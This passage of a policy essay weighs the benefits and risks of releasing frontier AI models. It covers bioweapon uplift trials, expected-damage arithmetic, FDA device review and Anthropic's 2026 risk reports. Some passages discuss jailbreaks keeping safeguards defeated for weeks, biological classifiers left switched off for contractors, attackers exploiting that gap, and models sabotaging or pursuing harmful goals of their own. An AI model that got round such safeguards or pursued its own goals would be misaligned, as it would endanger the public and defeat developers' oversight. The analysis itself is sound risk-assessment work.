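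Repeating a two-month laboratory trial for every release would be slow and expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using the relationship found in earlier trials:

predicted uplift = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Each β is the change in uplift when that score rises by one point. Suppose two older models scored 40 and 60 on a single benchmark and had uplifts of 1.2 and 1.6. A straight line through these points predicts an uplift of 2.0 for a new model that scores 80. The developer would then run a full trial only if the predicted uplift were worryingly high.

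This method is a sensible way to decide which models need a trial, but it is a poor substitute for running one. Too few trials are comparable to supply the data it needs, and a straight-line fit would miss a sudden jump, such as when a model first recommends the right materials.

### From uplift to expected damage

A safety case for misuse has to turn a ratio like 1.42 into an estimate of harm. The calculation has three terms:

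expected yearly damage = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose two serious attempts take place each year, each has a 0.05% chance of success, and a success costs $10 trillion. The yearly probability of catastrophe is then 0.1% and the expected yearly damage is $10 billion, as in the running example. An uplift of 1.42 raises each attempt's chance of success to 0.071% and the expected damage to $14.2 billion, so the release adds $4.2 billion. An uplift of 2.62, the top of the interval, adds $16.2 billion. At the bottom of the interval, 0.74, the release would reduce expected damage by $2.6 billion, because bad advice would hinder more attackers than good advice helped.

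The hypothetical model's users gain $10 billion, so the release breaks even at an uplift of 2. That is well inside the interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so even the largest laboratory trial so far could not establish whether the benefits exceed the expected damage. A study designed to detect only a fivefold uplift could not establish this either.

The problem gets worse if the developer counts only the $1 billion in benefit that its model adds beyond the next-best product. Suppose that product already multiplies attackers' chance of success by 1.42 compared with the internet, and the new model multiplies it by 1.5. The new model raises their chance of success by a further 5.6%. If the baseline damage of $10 billion already reflects the older product, the release adds $560 million in expected damage, which is less than the added benefit, so it still passes. But confirming such a small difference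 in a trial like Active Site's would take about 39,000 people in each group.

Safeguards can reduce each term. Vetting customers and monitoring accounts may deter some attempts. Classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, can block help to attackers who try anyway. The damage from a successful attack depends largely on public health services and other defences outside the developer's control.

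If safeguards prevent a share s of attackers from getting useful help, the calculation becomes:

added damage = (uplift − 1) × (1 − s) × baseline damage

The next table shows how large s must be for the hypothetical release to break even.

| Uplift without safeguards | Added damage without safeguards | Share to stop if benefit is $10 billion | Share to stop if benefit is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
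| 1.32 | $3.2 billion | 0% | 69% |
| 1.42 | $4.2 billion | 0% | 76% |
| 2.62 | $16.2 billion | 38% | 94% |
| 4.16 | $31.6 billion | 68% | 97% |

An uplift study does not show whether safeguards can stop that many attackers. Anthropic argues in its February 2026 risk report that non-experts would need help with dozens of queries over weeks or months to make a known weapon. A jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) would therefore have to keep working throughout that time. The company had earlier predicted that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in five to ten. It knew of none in the six months or more before the report, although it took longer than it had hoped to fix some jailbreaks that testers found privately.

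Safeguards can also fail because nobody switched them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on some contractors' conversations for eleven months. Mowshowitz puts the number of people involved at about 50,000. A gap affecting as many people would cover 0.1% of the hypothetical model's 50 million users. If the safeguards otherwise stopped 90% of attackers, and attackers were no more common among contractors than among other users, the share of attackers getting help would rise only from 10% to 10.1%. The increase could be larger if attackers learned of the gap and applied to become contractors.

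Evidence about the number of misuse attempts comes mainly from abuse that developers detect. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and assesses how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each attacker's work. Such reports show that some people try to misuse models but omit anyone who avoids detection or uses another company's product. The number of attempts, which is the first term in the calculation, is therefore as uncertain as the second term.

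### Does the probability of an attack scale with uplift?

The figures of $4.2 billion and $16.2 billion assume that the probability of catastrophe rises in proportion to novices' success at laboratory tasks. There are reasons to expect both smaller and larger increases.

The estimate is too high if most of the existing risk comes from experts or well-funded groups who would gain little from the same help. If novices account for only a fifth of the baseline damage, an uplift of 1.42 adds $840 million and an uplift of 2.62 adds $3.24 billion, so the release passes either way. The Active Site trial provides no evidence about that share.

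The estimate would be higher if AI helped at several stages of an attack. If there were three independent stages and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the overall uplift would be 1.42³, or 2.86, and the release would add $18.6 billion. But the stages may not be independent, since a person who manages the first is more likely to manage the next. The pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks already accounts for this and is much lower, at 1.32. However, the trial provided the laboratory and materials, so it could not measure whether AI would help someone obtain them.

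AI might also encourage more people to attempt misuse. If the number of attempts rose by half and the chance of success rose to 1.42 times the baseline, the probability of catastrophe would be 2.13 times the baseline. The added damage would be $11.3 billion, enough to turn a net benefit into a net loss. An experiment cannot measure this effect, because the researchers decide who attempts the tasks.

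GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* builds a model from historical cases, expert judgement and forecasts based on comparable events, rather than assuming simple proportionality. In its main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can carry out a demanding biological task by ten percentage points and helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths or $100 billion in damage a year.

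The increase of 0.85 percentage points implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths, or nearly $12 trillion in damage, per epidemic. This is close to the $10 trillion in the running example. The probability of an attack is therefore the main reason GovAI's added damage is so much larger than $4.2 billion.

The Active Site trial does not quite rule out a ten-point rise. The confidence interval for its main result extends to 2.62 times the control group's rate of 6.6%, an increase of nearly 11 points. The upper limit of the pooled estimate for the same three tasks is an increase of about 9 points. Neither figure transfers directly to GovAI's scenario, because the participants were mostly undergraduates and their tasks only stood in for the real ones. Still, the comparison shows that a trial with no significant result can be compatible with $100 billion a year in added damage.

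### Anthropic's estimate for novel weapons

Novices' performance is weak evidence about what well-resourced groups could do, so the risk from those groups requires a different calculation. Anthropic's February report describes a chain of three events: a group tries to design an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon, it succeeds, and someone uses the weapon or releases it by accident. The report calls each step plausible and the whole sequence highly unlikely, but gives no figures.

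Anthropic supplied the figures in August. As Mowshowitz reports them, each threat actor has a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, and each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success. A successful weapon then has a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Multiplying the three steps gives the range for one actor:

low end: 1% × 1% × 5% = 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000

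high end: 10% × 10% × 20% = 0.2%, or 1 in 500

Anthropic's overall estimates are ten times higher at both ends, which implies that it assumed about ten actors. The number of actors affects the estimate as much as any of the probabilities. With 30 actors, the range would be roughly 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 17.

Anthropic's low end assumes ten actors with a 1% chance each of making an attempt, or 0.1 expected attempts. That is hard to reconcile with the credible evidence, cited in its February report, that secret chemical and biological weapons programs already exist. If one of them is trying to build a weapon of this kind, the calculation should start from at least one attempt, and the range becomes 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50. The top does not change because ten actors with a 10% chance each already amount to one expected attempt.

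Mowshowitz thinks several of the probabilities are too low. He expects that large nations would try much more often if they believed they could succeed, and he calls the estimate for use "crazy low", especially for accidental release. He also points out that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps.

Even the middle of Anthropic's range depends on how it is calculated. Using the arithmetic midpoint of each step (5.5%, 5.5% and 12.5%) gives about 1 in 260 per decade for ten actors, while using the geometric midpoint, which is the same ratio from both ends, gives 1 in 1,000. A net-benefit case needs a probability-weighted average, so Anthropic would have to specify how likely it considers each part of the range.

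For a $10 trillion loss, the full range gives expected damage of $50 million to $20 billion a year. The loss could be far larger. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expects that a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. If that came to $100 trillion, the range would be $500 million to $200 billion a year.

These estimates cover the total risk, but a net-benefit case needs the risk that a release adds. Suppose ten actors each have a 10% chance of making an attempt, and a finished weapon has a 20% chance of use per decade. If a new model doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds from 5% to 10%, the risk rises from 1% to 2% per decade. The increase is 0.1 percentage points a year, which equals the break-even probability for the hypothetical model. Anthropic's trials with PhD graduates come closest to testing such a change, but they produced a judgement that the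 plans were flawed, which nobody can convert into a probability of success.

### What uplift studies leave out

In an uplift study, researchers measure how much a person improves at a task and treat that improvement as a danger. But most people who want help in a biology laboratory are students and researchers, and Romero-Severson and colleagues note that the same improvement could speed up scientific discovery. In Active Site's study, the group using AI finished one task about six days sooner, which would be a benefit in a university course. The developer has to estimate that benefit separately.

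An estimate of net benefit also has to count the benefits that legitimate users lose because of safeguards. Suppose filters stop 80% of attackers but also block harmless biology questions, reducing users' benefits by 1%. With an uplift of 1.42, the filters prevent $3.36 billion in expected damage and reduce users' benefits by $100 million. They are worthwhile in this example, though the loss would be larger if they blocked the users who gain most from the model. Anthropic tries to limit this loss by exempting vetted researchers, but an attacker could obtain or steal an exemption.

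Defensive uses are missing as well. If the hypothetical model helped scientists develop better vaccines and cut the damage from any attack by 10%, total expected damage with an uplift of 1.42 would fall from $14.2 billion to about $12.8 billion. A 30% cut would cancel out the increase. Anthropic said in its February report that it is hard to envision AI-assisted countermeasures outweighing the risks in biology, in contrast to cybersecurity. The company gave Mythos Preview to selected partners to help them find and fix weaknesses in important software.

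An AI system might also cause harm without anyone misusing it, either by pursuing a harmful goal of its own or by making a mistake. A study of human volunteers would not reveal these risks, so a developer has to add them to the result of any uplift study. In the running example, an uplift of 1.42 leaves a net benefit of $5.8 billion. If loss of control added 0.05 percentage points to the yearly probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the net benefit would fall to $0.8 billion.

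## How medical-device regulators test a benefit claim

Uplift studies measure only harm, but medical-device regulators can weigh benefit and harm together, often using a single trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,600 devices that use AI, but it required very few of their makers to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### Three routes to the US market

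Makers of high-risk devices need premarket approval from the FDA, which must find reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. As part of this, the FDA weighs the device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness. A company with a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can request De Novo classification instead. Probable benefits must still outweigh probable risks, but a low-risk device can pass with a smaller benefit, according to the FDA's guidance for both routes, *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019).

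The third route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the company has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technology and performance. The company doesn't have to show that the benefits of either device exceed its risks.

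Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted the AI devices that had used each route by June 2026. The review times in the table come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which covers 952 AI devices authorised by 2024.

| Route | What the company has to show | AI authorisations | Median review |
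|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Probable benefit outweighs probable harm, for a high-risk device | 21 (1.3%) | 349 days |
| De Novo | Probable benefit outweighs probable harm, for a new device of low or moderate risk | 40 (2.5%) | 264 days |
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to an existing device | 1,553 (96.2%) | 134 days |

Fewer than 4% of the authorisations therefore required a case for net benefit. Some imbalance is expected, since the first device of its kind faces the full test and later devices can cite that first device. Of the 40 De Novo grants, 22 created categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 devices through 510(k). But Alshahrani also cites research that traced the predicates of many AI devices back to products without AI.

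Small losses can also build up from one 510(k) clearance to the next, as they can when each AI developer measures risk against the latest rival system. If the FDA cleared every new test whose detection rate was up to one percentage point below its predicate's, ten clearances could lower the rate from 87% to 77%.

### How the FDA weighs benefits and risks

Under the guidance, FDA reviewers consider what type of benefit a device offers, how large it is, what share of patients will experience it and how long it lasts. They also consider how severe, frequent and long-lasting the harms are and, for a diagnostic test, the consequences of a wrong result. Other factors are the quality of the evidence, the available alternatives and patients' views. Warnings, training and post-approval studies can make a doubtful case acceptable.

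The FDA does not convert these factors into dollars or combine them with a formula. One hypothetical example in the guidance is an implant for a severe chronic condition that no other treatment has helped. The implant has a 75% chance of helping a patient substantially, and the surgery has a 1% chance of killing them. Most patients are willing to take that risk, and the FDA says it would probably approve the implant. If a safer treatment existed, the same trial results might not be enough. The FDA acknowledges in the guidance that new therapies can make a decision outdated in this way.

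Under the guidance, a small benefit can outweigh the risks if enough patients experience it. Rare, severe harms are harder to include, because the guidance generally limits probable risks to those supported by valid scientific evidence and excludes "theoretical" ones. The same rule applies to benefits. This sensibly keeps speculation out of a decision about an implant, but a reviewer who applied the rule to a general-purpose AI model might leave out the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

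### An AI test for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In April 2018, the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, software that screens photographs taken at a primary care clinic for the disease and indicates whether the doctor should refer the patient. No specialist has to interpret the images. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which shows how the agency applied its test.

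IDx-DR is intended only to detect worse-than-mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, using one model of camera. The label warns doctors not to rely on it for glaucoma or any other disease.

The manufacturer, IDx, enrolled 900 such patients at 10 primary care sites. For part of the study, it sought out people with high blood sugar so that more participants would have the disease. The camera operators had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. Expert readers then graded a separate, more detailed set of images without knowing the software's results. IDx had set minimum performance goals in advance of 85% for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the test detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of patients without it whom the test correctly clears).

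The results covered 819 patients:

| | Experts found disease | Experts found no disease |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |

sensitivity = 173 ÷ (173 + 25) = 87.4%

specificity = 556 ÷ (556 + 65) = 89.5%

Both figures exceeded the goals, but the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.9%, so the true value could be below 85%. Another 35 patients had no complete expert grading. If all of them had had the disease, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

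The FDA could accept a test that missed one case in eight because the errors do limited harm. A patient with a false positive goes to an eye specialist, which people with diabetes should do every year anyway. A false negative can delay treatment, but retinopathy progresses slowly and later screenings offer more chances to find it. Those screenings help mainly because the disease becomes easier to detect as it advances. The test identified every patient in the trial whose retinopathy had reached a more advanced grade. Repeating the test soon after a miss would probably produce another miss, since 23 of the 24 people IDx imaged ten times each got the same result every time.

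The case for benefit also depended on what patients would do without the test. An FDA official quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* said about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor each year. If only half of the trial's 198 patients with the disease would otherwise have had an exam, and the exam never missed a case, doctors would have found 99 cases, compared with the software's 173.

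Finding a case can save a patient's sight only if treatment follows. If patients relied on the software instead of their yearly exam, at least 57% of those correctly referred would have to see a specialist to match the original 99. IDx's trial did not measure how many referred patients saw a specialist, or whether anyone kept better vision. The FDA inferred the health benefit from what doctors already knew about early treatment, and concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks. It had no specific information on patients' views, and it gave no figure for the net benefit.

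### From accuracy to health in breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, followed patients for longer. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the country's screening program. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two still read the highest-risk ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard reading, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes a later analysis, in which the rates were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 with standard reading, a 29% increase, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

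Finding more cancers does not always benefit patients, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm and are treated unnecessarily. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. If AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

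*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results for nearly 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call AI "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

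ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. That is the best estimate, but the trial did not establish a reduction, since the interval also includes an 18% increase. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers as well (75 against 89), though the researchers presented this comparison as descriptive.

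The clearest improvement was in sensitivity, which rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. In a screening trial, researchers calculate it as follows:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If AI had prevented no interval cancers and the rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%, because every extra cancer found at screening raises it, whether or not that cancer was dangerous. AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers might have caused harm after the follow-up ended, and the European panel considers most of them clinically important because they were small but invasive. The trial cannot show how many women will live longer because of the extra detection.

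MASAI is still good evidence for using the software, because patients were probably no worse off and radiologists gained time for other work. The trial compared the software with the existing service in more than 100,000 women, and a test on stored images cannot replace that comparison. For example, Google's mammography software detected more cancers than the first human reader in 115,973 past mammograms. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran it at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, the new cases differed enough to require recalibration.

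### Devices cleared without clinical testing

Evidence as strong as MASAI's is rare. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* finds that, at the time of authorisation, companies had reported clinical performance studies for half of the AI devices and stated that they had done none for a quarter. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three had trials whose main outcome was something patients directly experience, such as survival or quality of life. The researchers found trials through links in FDA summaries and automated literature searches, so they probably missed some. Even if there were several times as many trials, most devices would still lack public evidence that they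 improve health.

Recalls provide some evidence on whether devices work well without clinical testing. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled. Of the 182 recall events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty.

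*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar raw difference among 903 devices. Companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Much of the gap may reflect the type of product, because devices that combine software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone. In a statistical model that accounted for this and other features, a typical device with no earlier safety reports had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. The uncertainty ranges for these two estimates overlap heavily.

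Skipping clinical tests may therefore raise the risk of a recall, but by less than the raw figures suggest. Recalls are also a poor measure of benefit, because a maker has no reason to recall a device that works as described but helps nobody.

### Clinical evaluation in the EU

The EU requires clinical evidence even for a device that resembles an existing one. Under its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, every manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, a documented assessment of whether clinical data support the device's safety, performance and claimed benefit. The regulation defines a clinical benefit as a meaningful and measurable effect on a patient's health, or a positive effect on patient management or public health, so a better diagnosis can qualify. The manufacturer must also show that the balance of benefit and risk is acceptable. A notified body, an organisation designated by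 a national authority, checks the evaluation for all but the lowest-risk devices.

The EU's clinical evaluation requirement covers more devices than the FDA's benefit-risk test, but it does not require a trial of each one. A manufacturer can use published studies or data from a device that it shows to be equivalent. If it can justify doing without clinical data, it may rely on laboratory and performance tests. Every EU clinical evaluation therefore contains a written argument for the benefit, but the strength of the evidence varies.

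Manufacturers must also keep collecting clinical data after a device goes on sale and publish safety notices when they correct a problem. These notices can be informative outside Europe. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 7 of the 25 AI devices that appeared only in European notices, compared with 22 of the 826 in neither the European nor the US safety records. The same fault can lead to both a notice and a recall, so the notices do not necessarily give early warning.

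### When the device changes

A trial tests one version of a device, but software companies release new versions often. IDx had to give the FDA a protocol specifying how large a change to IDx-DR would require another submission. In June 2021, the FDA cleared a later version through 510(k) without new clinical data. According to Innolitics, IDx supplied software and usability tests and referred to the 2018 trial.

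The FDA's TPLC database shows that rival tests from AEYE Health and Eyenuk have entered the market as substantially equivalent. The 2018 decision requires clinical performance data for every device in this category, so equivalence is a stricter standard here than for many other AI products.

Since 2022, US law has also allowed companies to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how the company will assess them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The agency published guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems that continue to learn do not need a new assessment for changes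 that the provider documented in the first one.

An update can improve accuracy without improving the outcome that matters. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the shares were 44.5% and 45.0%, so the update brought no improvement. A company that tested only the cancers found at screening could claim progress but would have little reason to expect fewer interval cancers.

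Change control plans work when a company knows what it is going to change. The developer of a general-purpose model may replace the whole model within months and discover some of its new abilities only afterwards. A developer could not have described a jump like Fable 5.2's on the Remote Labor Index in advance.

### Generative AI

As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March, the FDA gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which brings priority review. IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA has also cleared a triage tool from Aidoc that uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks and that need not generate text or images.

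In September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI. According to DHInsights, the agency acknowledges in the paper that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI. A chatbot can receive more kinds of questions than anyone could test.

The FDA suggests assessing competency instead, loosely following how medical schools train and examine doctors. A company would first test its device on benchmarks, then confirm its performance in clinical use. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* explains that the requirements would depend on how much autonomy the device has and how serious the medical consequences could be. Companies might also have to monitor the underlying foundation model after release.

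This approach resembles how society licenses people for jobs with unpredictable demands. But a medical exam is informative partly because people who can answer its questions usually have other skills it does not test. An AI model can pass the same exam and still fail at something any doctor would find easy, so the clinical confirmation matters more for a model than for a person.

Under the framework in an FDA discussion paper, the agency would test the finished medical product and not the foundation model inside it, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The company selling the product would have to demonstrate its benefit, but the model's developer could still release the model for every other purpose without demonstrating benefit. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper is not guidance. Reuter (2026) reports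 in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments and still plans to develop a policy.

Many health-related uses of AI will probably remain outside any such policy. The FDA has authority over software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, but US law excludes administrative and general wellness tools and some that support doctors' decisions. A general-purpose chatbot can give medical advice to millions of people without its developer claiming that it diagnoses anything. The Department of Veterans Affairs found its staff using such chatbots to write clinical notes.

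### What the test depends on

The FDA could judge IDx-DR because several conditions held at once, and a general-purpose model meets few of them.

| Condition | IDx-DR | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed use | Detecting one disease with one camera | Whatever users ask for |
| Defined population | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Anyone with access |
| Comparator | Expert grading of the same patients' eyes | Differs by user and task |
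| Measurable outcome | Sensitivity and specificity | Available for some tasks |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the patient who may benefit | For a catastrophe, mostly people who do not use the model |

A developer can supply some of what is missing. Productivity trials provide a comparator and a measurable outcome for particular tasks, and limiting early access to a known group gives a better-defined population. But IDx needed 900 patients to test one use. Trials of that size for each of a model's 100 most common uses would need 90,000 participants, and the results would not cover the remaining uses.

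Who bears the harm is a more basic problem, because better trials would not change it. The FDA can give weight to patients' preferences because the person who accepts an implant's risks is usually the one who hopes to benefit. It considers a risk unreasonable if no reasonable patient would accept it in exchange for the benefit.

Suppose the hypothetical model adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The added expected loss is $20 billion a year, twice the users' total gain, so the release fails a net-benefit test. But if the loss fell equally on the world's 8 billion people, each of the 50 million users would expect to lose $2.50 a year and gain $200. Practically all of them would accept that trade, so a survey of their preferences would show strong support for release. Almost all of the expected loss would fall on the other 7.95 billion people,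 who gain nothing from the model and would not be included in a study of its users.

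## Anthropic's risk-benefit determinations of 2026

In February and August 2026, Anthropic published risk reports that each concluded that the benefits of its work outweigh the risks. The reports are the fullest public attempt by a frontier developer to make a net-benefit case. Anthropic needed no outside approval for its conclusion, whereas IDx had to convince the FDA that its eye test was worth the risk.

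### What the policy requires

Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keep its models' absolute risk at acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that commitment. Anthropic's reason, given in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now commits only to its own plans and recommends stricter standards for the industry. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

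Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, then the overall risk. It must then make a "risk-benefit determination", explaining whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The policy sets no method, unit or threshold for this determination.

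Anthropic publishes the reports on a schedule rather than with each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but it does not have to reassess the benefits. Anthropic can therefore release a model before publishing any judgement that the model's benefits outweigh its risks.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The procedure is stricter when Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own systems add little to that risk. It must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors', analyse the benefits of staying at the frontier, and describe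 what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this marginal-risk argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic rates the industry-wide risk itself, so it also decides whether the stricter procedure applies.

### The February determination

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers four threats. The company rated three of them "very low" risk: sabotage by its own models, automated research that speeds up dangerous technologies, and help with making known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. For each threat, it considered both the risk its systems add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second assessment can reveal risk that accumulates across developers.

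These ratings are hard to use in a cost-benefit calculation because Anthropic attached no probabilities to them. Many people would call a yearly probability of 0.001% or 0.01% very low, but for a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $100 million a year at 0.001% and $1 billion a year at 0.01%.

Anthropic grouped the benefits under three headings: supporting especially beneficial uses of AI, making safety practices easy enough for other developers to adopt, and informing policymakers and the public. Its examples include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, published methods for preventing jailbreaks, and its support for California's SB 53. It also reported that more than 10,000 scientists had used its connections to scientific literature and tools in the previous 28 days. Anthropic did not add these benefits up, but it concluded that its development and deployment to date "pass a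 societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to carry out such activities.

A rough total of the benefits would have allowed a comparison with the risk. If each of the 10,000 scientists gained $10,000 a year, the benefit would be $100 million a year, which would offset an increase of 0.001 percentage points (one in 100,000) in the yearly probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The benefit might therefore be large enough if "very low" means one in a million, but not if it means one in ten thousand.

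Many of the other benefits would come from making a catastrophe less likely, so Anthropic could have compared them with the risks without putting a price on either:

net change in risk = risk its models add + risk from speeding up rivals − risk its safety work removes

Suppose Anthropic's example and advice lower the yearly probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.09%. That would offset 0.01 percentage points of added risk, whether the catastrophe cost $1 trillion or $100 trillion. The company would still have to estimate its influence on other developers, and its list of publications and policy positions does not provide that estimate.

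The middle term is a weakness in the determination. Anthropic acknowledged that it may help rivals build powerful systems sooner, because they can train models on Claude's outputs, learn from leaked or published techniques, and attract more investment once Anthropic has shown that a capability is profitable. It also gave reasons why faster progress might reduce risk, such as preserving the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. It said the overall effect on risk was not obvious and treated this effect as a caveat. But a company at the frontier produces both the safety work and the acceleration. If the acceleration added 0.01 percentage points of risk in the example above, it would cancel the whole benefit.

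### Benefits of a company or of a model

Anthropic listed only benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole. This sensible baseline explains why the value that millions of people get from Claude hardly appears, since most of them could switch to a rival product.

However, the listed benefits come mainly from Anthropic's position as a frontier company. A net-benefit case for one model would have to show how much that position depends on releasing the model. Suppose the position is worth $5 billion a year to the world, and withholding the model would lower the company's chance of keeping it by five percentage points. The expected benefit of the release would then be $250 million a year. A developer that counted the full $5 billion for every release would justify 20 times as much risk.

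There is some evidence that Anthropic can keep its place at the frontier without releasing every model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was using a model internally that it had no plans to release. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to sell. The company kept its place at the frontier while withholding this model, though it would probably lose it by withholding every new model for a year.

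Anthropic has published evidence of its models' benefits separately, in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The report describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude during an Ebola outbreak to produce situation reports in under an hour instead of up to a day. It also says that security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. A determination about a particular model could include these benefits, but the developer would first need to estimate how many of the flaws another model would have found, and how long an older model would have taken to write the same reports.

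The determination also compared too few options. Anthropic weighed continuing its work against losing its place at the frontier, but it could also have delayed a release, restricted access or spent more on safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how developers build and test their systems. If he is right, these alternatives could carry different risks, so showing that the current approach is better than stopping does not show that it is the best one available.

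### METR's review

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines one part of the February report, the claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. METR agrees with the conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate to establish it.

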